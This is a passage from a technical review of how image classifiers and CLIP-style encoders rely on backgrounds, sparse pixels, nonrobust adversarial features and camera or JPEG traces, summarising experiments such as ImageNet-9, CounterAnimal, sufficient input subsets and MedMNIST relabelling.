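Backgrounds also carry a lot of information. Networks trained on backgrounds with the objects removed reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. An ordinary classifier may not use all of this information, but other tests suggest that it relies on backgrounds considerably. For about 35% of pictures, classifiers trained on the nine classes identified the object correctly in the original photograph but not when it was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the classifiers needed the background to get these pictures right, although the pasting itself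 may again have caused some of the failures.

The worst backgrounds had a larger effect than the average gap. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. A single insect background could make it label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. More accurate networks tended to be better at exploiting backgrounds, yet they also suffered less when the backgrounds changed.

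Researchers using Waterbirds measure reliance on the background by worst-group accuracy instead of a gap. The dataset combines bird photographs from CUB with scenes from Places (*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, 2022). Researchers usually also report average accuracy weighted by the training proportions (*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, 2022), so rare combinations of bird and background have very little influence on the average.

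Weighting has a large effect on accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.1% on the weighted average, 88.1% when all four combinations counted equally, and 70.7% on the worst combination. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% on the worst combination, also with ordinary training. The gap of more than ten points between these baselines is a reason to be careful with small improvements on this dataset.

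Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 also suit different purposes. The correlation in Waterbirds is planted in the training pictures, so the dataset shows how a training method handles a known shortcut. ImageNet-9 can test a classifier already trained on ordinary photographs, where correlations between objects and backgrounds occur naturally.

### Five thousand judgements

Tests like these require someone to suspect the background first. Singla and Feizi instead used a network to propose features and asked people to judge them. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because, in such networks, units in the layer just before the output often respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they picked the five units that contributed most to the answer, measured by a unit's average activation times its weight for that class.

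Crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated a unit most strongly, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the pictures altered to amplify whatever the unit responded to. They also saw the class name, a definition and three example photographs. They decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair of class and feature, and the pair counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

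*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset from 232 classes to all 1,000, with five features per class. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. The same feature could be core for one class and spurious for another. Mountains, for example, are essential to "valley" and "volcano" but only accompany "alpine ibex" and "ski".

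A second group of workers checked whether each unit responded to the same thing in a larger set of pictures. This was true for 96.5% of the units labelled core but only 86.8% of those labelled spurious, so the spurious labels are less reliable.

To test other classifiers, the team added noise either to the core region of each picture or to everything else, and compared the accuracies. If *C* is the accuracy with noise outside the core region and *S* the accuracy with noise inside it, then

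relative core sensitivity = (*C* − *S*) / (2 · min(*m*, 1 − *m*)), where *m* = (*C* + *S*)/2.

The score divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy, so a network does not score well just because it tolerates noise. A ResNet-50 with *C* = 52.0% and *S* = 12.1% has an average accuracy of about 32% and a gap of about 40 points out of a possible 64, which gives a score of 0.62. Among 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41, and transformers, which relate image patches to one another through attention, averaged 0.23. Adversarially trained ResNets scored slightly lower than ordinary ones.

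The count of 630 covers only spurious features that people can see. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss spurious signals with no location, such as gender or race, which heatmaps and amplified pictures cannot display. They also used an adversarially trained network because its features make sense to people, but such training may discourage faint patterns that an ordinary classifier uses. The workers saw only five of the network's 2,048 units for each class. A class with no spurious features listed in Salient ImageNet could therefore still have some.

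### Polar bears on grass

CLIP models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web instead of a fixed list of labels. They have one encoder for pictures and another for text, and training makes their outputs similar for matching pairs. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular list of classes. CLIP models did unusually well on altered versions of ImageNet, which raised hopes that they relied less on spurious features.

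Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that those tests targeted correlations in ImageNet rather than those in CLIP's own training data. They collected animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on them. For each of 45 animals, they compared an easy group of photographs, with the background on which the model did best, with a hard group, with the background on which it did worst. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

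The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models. ViT stands for vision transformer, and B and L are two model sizes.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's web data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
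| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered for quality | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops in accuracy, but more training data alone did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues also stress that ImageNet models often lost less accuracy than CLIP models. That comparison favours the ImageNet models, because the team deliberately built the hard group from photographs with the backgrounds on which a CLIP model had done worst. This selection was meant to expose CLIP's weaknesses, so the dataset cannot show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general.

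It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background, because a vulture in a tree may be smaller, partly hidden or in a different pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that isolates the object from its surroundings. The gap between easy and hard photographs was still around 10% for one strong model and 6% for another, so the background cannot be the only cause.

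Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors one by one. They grouped similar patches of a picture, blocked each group in turn and measured how much the picture's match with the model's chosen label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the object. The CLIP model they studied misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Per 100 photographs, background-driven errors rose from about two in the easy group to just over three in the hard group, while total errors rose by more than 14. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

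This method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. If snow normally helps a model choose "polar bear" over another kind of bear, removing the snow can cause a mistake even though the model is now using only the animal. Agarwal and colleagues would count that mistake as a confusion between similar animals. CounterAnimal probably has the opposite problem and overstates reliance on backgrounds.

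To control the conditions better, they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background. Accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, but some classes showed little or no drop and others fell by more than 50 points. The editing itself may have caused some of the drop. They then varied the object's size, position and viewpoint and tested 18 CLIP-type models. Shrinking the object did the most harm. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the share of errors caused by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%, and for one model it reached 50.7%. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the background still caused about 30% of their errors on small objects. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on cues that cover a large area.

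CLIP does better than ordinary classifiers on some tests and worse on others. Singla and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest core sensitivity of all their models. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers but did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture. Burgert and colleagues found CLIP the most similar to people, but they altered only shape, texture and colour. A model could handle all three as people do and still rely on the background.

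### Models that answer in words

Multimodal models connect an image encoder, often one from CLIP, to a language model so that they can answer questions about pictures. They could inherit the encoder's shortcuts and add associations learned from text. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers per photograph. The models' accuracy was only 10.0 and 8.3 points lower on the hard group than on the easy one, but they recognised fewer than half of the animals even in the easy group, so the small drops are weak evidence of robustness.

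Later tests focus on scenes that contradict expectations. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which models recognised objects less well in unexpected surroundings and reported absent objects that would normally be there. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on pictures meant to separate seeing from common sense. Most models scored only about 30% on questions about an object's colour.

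*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers the widest range of cues. The researchers started with questions about real pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. People and models picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation, and the researchers checked these with synthetic pictures that varied the suspected cue. The final set has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of correlation. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Training on examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and accuracy also improved on kinds not included in the training.

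Every question derives from a mistake by GPT-4o, so the 37.1% does not estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use. Other models shared many of those mistakes, which suggests that the correlations are common in web data rather than specific to GPT-4o. As of late 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence of how much the newest models depend on the same cues.

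## Can a classifier decide on evidence that means nothing to people?

Classifiers can give confident and correct answers from patterns that mean nothing to people, even in plain view. These patterns differ from backgrounds and textures, which people can see as soon as a test draws attention to them. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that mask nearly all of a picture without changing the classifier's answer. The rest comes from experiments that change pictures so slightly that people still see the same object, then train a new classifier on labels that fit only those changes.

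### Fifty-one pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. To detect this, they looked for the few pixels that a classifier needs to give the same answer.

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

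f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen class, x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. Masking replaces a pixel with the average value across all pictures. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), who introduced the method in *What made you do this?*, preferred the average to zero because zeros changed predictions more.

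A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so nobody can check every possible subset. The method uses backward selection instead:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and note the classifier's confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence lowers confidence the least, and put it on top of a stack.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore pixels from the top of the stack, so that the last one masked comes back first.
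5. Stop when confidence reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the sufficient input subset.

The search continues to the last pixel because confidence can dip below the threshold and recover later. The resulting subset may not be the smallest possible, but masking any one of its pixels lowers confidence below the threshold.

The full search runs the classifier about 525,000 times for one CIFAR-10 picture, which takes 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet picture with 89,401 pixels would need about four billion runs. Carter and colleagues developed Batched Gradient SIS for pictures of this size. Each step uses one backward pass through the network to estimate how masking each pixel would affect confidence, then masks the 100 pixels that seem least necessary. About 900 steps cover the whole picture. The subsets still reach the threshold, because the method checks the classifier's actual confidence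 at the end, but they may be larger than those from the full search.

The team ran the full search on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For pictures that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, the average subset contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26. The team then kept the top 5% of pixels in every picture, about 51, and masked the rest. On average, the networks were slightly more confident on these masked pictures than on the full ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with "selected" pixels chosen by backward selection.

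| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Four people classified 100 of these pictures, first with 5% of the pixels, then 30%, then 50%. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people on full CIFAR-10 pictures. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour explains the small advantage over guessing at 5%, since blue suggests an aeroplane, ship or bird.

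Four people is a very small sample, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. They saw no training examples, whereas the networks in the last two rows of the table had trained on thousands of masked pictures. But the networks in the second row hadn't trained on masked pictures either, and they still scored over 92%.

Different networks relied on different pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. VGG16 reached 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. Averaging several networks' outputs produced larger subsets, as one would expect if each network responds to different pixels.

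Networks needed smaller pixel subsets for their wrong answers than for their right ones, even though they were less confident when wrong. Overconfidence does not seem to explain the small subsets in general. Adjusting ResNet18 so that its confidence better matched its accuracy increased its average subset only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders, away from the object. For a pizza they fell mainly on the plate's edge and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. These examples are partly ordinary background shortcuts, which people can name once they see the pixels. The scattered dots in the CIFAR-10 pictures are harder to describe.

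Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network also gave at least 99% confidence to sparse subsets of pixels that look like nonsense. They conclude that adversarial robustness alone does not prevent overinterpretation. This supports the claim that a network can be robust to pixel changes and still rely on hidden cues, but only weakly, because the evidence consists of example pictures and the human test used subsets from only the three ordinary networks. Masking 95% of a picture is also a far larger change than those used in adversarial training.

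### Is a masked picture fair evidence?

A picture with 95% of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's answer may reveal little about how it classifies normal pictures. Networks trained on full pictures scored 10% on the random pixels in the table, no better than guessing. Networks trained on random pixels scored over 50%, so the pixels contained information that the first group could not use. The effect of masking also depends on the architecture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that, on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet-50 changed its answer sooner than a vision transformer as random parts disappeared.

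The search tries hundreds of thousands of masked pictures and keeps whichever pixels preserve the network's answer, so the network's high accuracy on the resulting subsets is largely a product of how they were selected. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports that a gradient-based search on vision transformers could also find subsets for arbitrary labels. For every random picture and random label tested, it found a subset that the network assigned to that label with over 90% confidence. The paper compares the method to an adversarial attack. If a network can classify some pixels of a dog picture as "teapot", finding pixels that it classifies as "dog" does not prove that those pixels drove the original decision.

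The locations of the pixels also vary with the method used to find them. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the pictures, but the cluster moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. The gradient method instead placed many pixels near the edges. All of these subsets are sufficient, so none of them can be the one set of pixels that the network uses.

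Retraining partly answers the first objection. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels, with the true labels, and tested them on the selected pixels of new pictures. Masked pictures were normal inputs for these networks, which scored between 92.5% and 95.0%. A quirk in how the original network reacts to strange inputs would probably not help a new network predict the true labels of new pictures.

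However, the original network had seen each full picture before the search chose its pixels, so the choice can carry information that the pixels do not. If the search tended to keep pixels near the top for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could read the label from their positions alone. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this kind of leakage on CIFAR-10 by giving a network only the shape of the mask, with no pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full pictures. Those masks came from attribution methods, so the figure does not apply directly to backward selection. But *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that methods that use the predicted class can leak it in this way, and backward selection is one of them.

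Supplementary results from Carter and colleagues also suggest that the pixel subsets carry the predictions of the network used to select them. ResNet20 had 92.5% accuracy on full images, but 94.9% when trained and tested on pixels selected with ResNet18. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% on full images to 92.5% on pixels selected with ResNet20. In both cases, accuracy was close to that of the network used for selection on full images. Carter and colleagues instead interpret the transfer between architectures as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals regardless of the network. Both explanations may be partly right. Training a network on the pixel positions alone would help distinguish them.

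Retraining also produces a different network. Networks trained on selected pixels scored only 21% to 42% on full pictures, so they had not learned the same rule as the originals. Findings about the retrained networks may therefore not hold for the originals.

Random pixels avoid the leak because the picture doesn't influence which ones remain. A score of 50% to 54% from 51 random pixels is therefore the safest evidence in the table that sparse pixels carry a lot of information about the label. However, the study didn't test people on random pixels, and they might do better on those than on selected ones. On ImageNet the selection mattered much less. Inception v3 reached 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected tenth of the pixels and 64.5% on a random tenth, compared with 77.2% on full pictures. A tenth of an ImageNet picture is nearly 9,000 pixels, which may well leave the object recognisable.

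Models can also learn from very sparse images when the lasso, a statistical selection method, replaces backward selection. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used the lasso to delete over 97% of the pixels from each training picture, and the models still came within a few points of normal test accuracy. The choice of pixels may leak information here too, unless the lasso keeps the same positions in every picture.

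The masking experiments show that networks can classify pictures from very few pixels, but they are weaker evidence that networks rely on so few when the whole picture is available.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The other line of evidence avoids masking. Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

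E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ within the perturbation budget:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, the faint pattern described earlier might raise many pixel values by 0.01 for one class and lower them by 0.01 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can turn the first class's pattern into the second's by subtracting 0.02 from every value. The same change would leave the outline of a horse intact.

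To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only nonrobust features should predict the label. They started with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and chose a random target class for each training picture. If the target for a picture of a dog was "ship", for example, they altered the picture in 100 small steps, each computed to push the network's answer towards "ship". They kept the ℓ2 norm of the total change to at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 colour values, a change of that size would alter each value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale. The altered picture still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "ship" in the new training set.

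To a person, the labels in the finished set look random. The team trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on the original test pictures with their true labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of ships and help to identify them.

The team repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups, and the new network scored 87.9%. This score is less impressive because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so answering "dog" every time would score about 58% if the test pictures are spread evenly over all 203 classes.

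The changes might also have added a trace of robust, visible features, such as a faint hull. Gabriel Goh examined this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with this objection better. Instead of drawing the target at random, Ilyas and colleagues always used the next class on the list, so they labelled every dog "frog" and every frog "horse". Visible features now predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that had learned to call dog shapes "frog" would get every dog in the test wrong. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so it had learned a good deal from the faint patterns even though a clear visible cue was available.

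Not every adversarial change contains a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and that a new network learns nothing useful from them. Such changes exploit a flaw in one network. The relabelling result has otherwise held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups that discussed it in the online journal Distill replicated and extended it, including some that were initially sceptical.

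In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the nonrobust features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network's internal representations of the two matched. The altered pictures should contain mainly features that the robust network used. An ordinary network trained on them scored 85.4% on the normal CIFAR-10 test and 21.9% under attack with a budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, an ordinary network trained on the original pictures scored 0%, and an adversarially trained one scored 70.9%. So part of the vulnerability comes from the data, although removing features this way gave less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training did.

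In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) directly observed adversarial training remove faint features from a toy model. The inputs had 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and the model discarded exactly the 70 faint ones. This illustrates the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence about real photographs, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones and the model only had to reconstruct its input.

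### The same test on medical pictures

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection. These contained tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound images, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The team trained a convolutional network on each dataset and kept the training pictures that it classified correctly. They altered each picture towards a random class, changing each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, and relabelled it as that class. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone.

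The new networks scored well above chance on all five normal test sets. Their balanced accuracy, which averages over the classes so that a common class does not dominate, was 59.24% on the tissue slides of PathMNIST (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST (guessing gives 50%). To a specialist, the pictures in the relabelled sets would look normal but wrongly labelled. Mouton and colleagues used only random target classes, so a little leakage from visible features could have helped the networks, as in the first version of the original experiment.

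They then trained networks to rely less on nonrobust features, using a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss has one term for errors on unaltered pictures and another for how much the network's answer changes under attack. They tested the networks on unaltered test pictures and on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same pictures altered by noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for two of the datasets.

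| Dataset | Training | Normal pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | Ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Ordinary | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points. It helped on corrupted pictures in every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, where even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well. This exception means that a pattern can be fragile under a deliberate attack and still survive ordinary noise and blur.

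Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' losses under corruption to their reliance on nonrobust features. This is plausible, but adversarial training may help simply because it rewards a network for keeping its answer when pixels change a little, as they do in several of the corruptions. The team did not compare adversarial training with ordinary training on corrupted pictures, which they say might narrow the gap. They also used small pictures, one kind of network and artificial corruptions, so it is uncertain how the networks would do on scans from another hospital.

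### Are people really blind to these patterns?

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial changes to images have a small effect on human perception.

In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered pictures and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The participants made more errors when the change pushed networks towards the wrong class than when the researchers had flipped the same change upside down. Flipping the change kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. However, each pixel value could move by up to 32 steps, and a change that large may have covered up important details.

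The later experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette changed slightly towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other. They had to pick the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Because both questions used the same pairs, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain the result.

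With changes of at most 2 steps, people chose the picture that matched the question 52% of the time. A neural network not used to create the changes did so 85.3% of the time. The human rate was reliably above 50% and grew with the size of the change. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a plain-language account, adds that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

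Part of the effect may come from faint edges. In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared changes generated by a convolutional network with those from an attention-based network. People more often judged the attention-based network's changes to resemble the target class, and those changes contained stronger edges. People may therefore have responded to slight hints of shape rather than to everything that affects a network's output. The changes also came from groups of networks, so they may reflect patterns that many visual systems share more than the quirks of a single network.

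Earlier work with more obvious alterations gave mixed results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could predict a machine's label for many kinds of fooling images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement between people and machines to people guessing from superficial features such as colour, which was easier because the list of possible answers was short. When its researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

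People can be sensitive to some nonrobust features, so "invisible" is slightly too strong a word for them. These features still count as hidden cues because their influence is tiny and people cannot say what swayed them.

### When a useful pattern becomes a harmful shortcut

Hidden patterns can be core or spurious features. In tissue slides, a network might pick up a core feature, such as a faint regularity in how diseased cells are arranged that pathologists had overlooked, or a spurious one, such as a trace of the stain or scanner used for most of the diseased samples. Both patterns could be nonrobust and help a network in the relabelling experiment.

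Accuracy on the test sets in these studies cannot show whether a pattern belongs to the object or only to the dataset, because the test sets come from the same sources as the training data. Ilyas and colleagues call nonrobust features useful in the sense that they predict labels on such a test set. Carter and colleagues call the signals in their pixel subsets spurious because people cannot make sense of them. That use of the word is defensible, but it depends on whether people understand a pattern, not on whether the pattern belongs to the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* raises the same issue by asking whether such features are real aspects of the world.

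We also can't tell from a classifier's failure on corrupted images whether it relies on real signs of disease, because blur would erase a genuine pattern in the cells as readily as a trace of the scanner. The OctMNIST network that fell to 27.72% was too fragile to use on blurred scans, but that alone doesn't mean its cues were unrelated to the disease.

A better test for the tissue slides would be to scan the same samples on a second machine, or to collect data in which each scanner processes as many healthy samples as diseased ones. If accuracy drops on the same tissue, the network was relying on the scanner. If accuracy stays high on new scanners and new patients, the pattern may be worth keeping, even if nobody can yet explain it.

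## Can the camera or the file format sway a classifier?

Ordinary cameras, like medical scanners, leave traces in their pictures, and so does the software that later resizes, sharpens or compresses the files. Many files also carry Exif data, a record of the camera and its settings. But a classifier receives only the pixel values, so the camera and the file format can influence it only through those.

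### How the traces get there

A lens focuses each wavelength of light slightly differently, so the red, green and blue versions of an edge do not quite line up. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels, a step called demosaicing. According to *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), the demosaicing method typically differs between camera models. Exposure time and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light) affect how much random noise is in the picture. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) adds that the noise at one pixel is unrelated to the noise at the next until demosaicing mixes them.

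Software adds its own traces. Resizing or rotating a picture means calculating new pixel values from neighbouring old ones, which leaves detectable patterns, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) explains. Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a picture and a blurred copy of it:

sharpened = α · picture + (1 − α) · blurred copy.

With α = 2, a pixel with brightness 120 and blurred value 110 becomes 2 · 120 − 110 = 130.

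JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a number from a table. If that number is 10, a strength of 12 becomes 10 and a strength of 4 becomes 0, so faint detail disappears. Lower quality settings use larger numbers, and different programs use different tables. JPEG can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling). At high quality settings, most people would see no difference from the original.

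*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph, with the aim of teaching it about objects. The patches had gaps between them so that the network could not simply continue a line or texture. For some photographs, the network instead took a shortcut, using colours misaligned by the lens to work out where on the lens each patch had been, which made the task trivial.

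These traces can help predict a label because people photograph different things in different ways. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million web pictures with captions and Exif data, and used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, probably because photographers stand far from the players. Exposure times differed between photographs of birds and kitchens, and apertures differed between those of weddings and eyewear. Some camera settings also have visible effects, such as the blurred background that a wide aperture produces, so light JPEG compression is a clearer example of a hidden cue.

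### What 47 encoders retain

Ramos and colleagues compared 47 pretrained encoders to test whether they keep this information. Some were supervised, trained on ImageNet labels. Others were self-supervised, which means they learned without labels, mostly by matching altered versions of the same picture. The rest were vision-language encoders such as CLIP, trained on captioned pictures.

To test for processing traces, the team processed each ImageNet picture with a randomly chosen setting and trained a simple linear classifier to identify that setting from the encoder's output. The tasks covered six JPEG settings, three degrees of sharpening and three of resizing. Vision-language encoders did best, and some exceeded 80% on all three tasks, whereas guessing would score 17% on JPEG and 33% on the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

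Camera traces are harder to isolate, because a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. The team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif data, kept each photographer's pictures in either the training or the test set, and masked the central 95% of every picture. A linear classifier could identify the camera's maker from the remaining border more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Random guessing among the nine makers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subject and camera are correlated.

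Information that a classifier can read out doesn't necessarily affect recognition, so the team also tested whether it did. They labelled each test picture by its nearest neighbours, the reference pictures with the most similar encoder outputs. Suppose the test picture is a dog saved at JPEG quality 95. In the helpful arrangement, all the reference pictures of dogs also have quality 95 and all other reference pictures have quality 75. The harmful arrangement swaps the two qualities.

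An encoder unaffected by compression would have the same accuracy both times. The accuracy of the sensitive encoders changed significantly, most with JPEG compression, followed by sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method used in resizing usually made little difference. Vision-language encoders were again the most affected.

Accuracy fell only slightly when the reference pictures all had one setting and the test picture had another, or when the settings were random. Ordinary robustness tests resemble the first case because they change the test pictures without regard to the label. An encoder could therefore pass such a test and still mistake a dog for a cat when the dog's picture is compressed like the reference pictures of cats. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the helpful and harmful arrangements are extreme, because each test picture needed its own specially processed reference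 set.

To test image search with real cameras, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with a digital camera, usually an older one. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner. Every encoder did worse when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder that was nearly perfect when they came from the other type could fall below 85%. This test is closer to ordinary use, but the two types of camera may also differ visibly in colour or contrast, so hidden traces may not explain the whole drop.

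### Changing the correlation

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders keep these traces. Stojnić and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, tested whether the cause was a correlation between the traces and the labels in the training data. They used two main measures:

- Metadata prediction is the accuracy with which a linear classifier identifies a processing or camera setting from the encoder's output.
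- Semantic distraction is the gap in recognition accuracy between the helpful and harmful arrangements, |A(helpful) − A(harmful)|. For cameras, it is the gap between the two versions of the search test.

In the main experiment, they defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two kinds of chroma subsampling. They randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so about 45 classes shared each setting. Then they recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of several values of *p* from 0 to 100%.

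As *p* rose, the networks carried more information about JPEG settings, and semantic distraction increased. Accuracy on the ordinary test pictures barely changed at low values of *p* but fell substantially at high ones. Accuracy rose on test pictures compressed the same way as the training set, so a developer who split this collection at random would have seen only the improvement.

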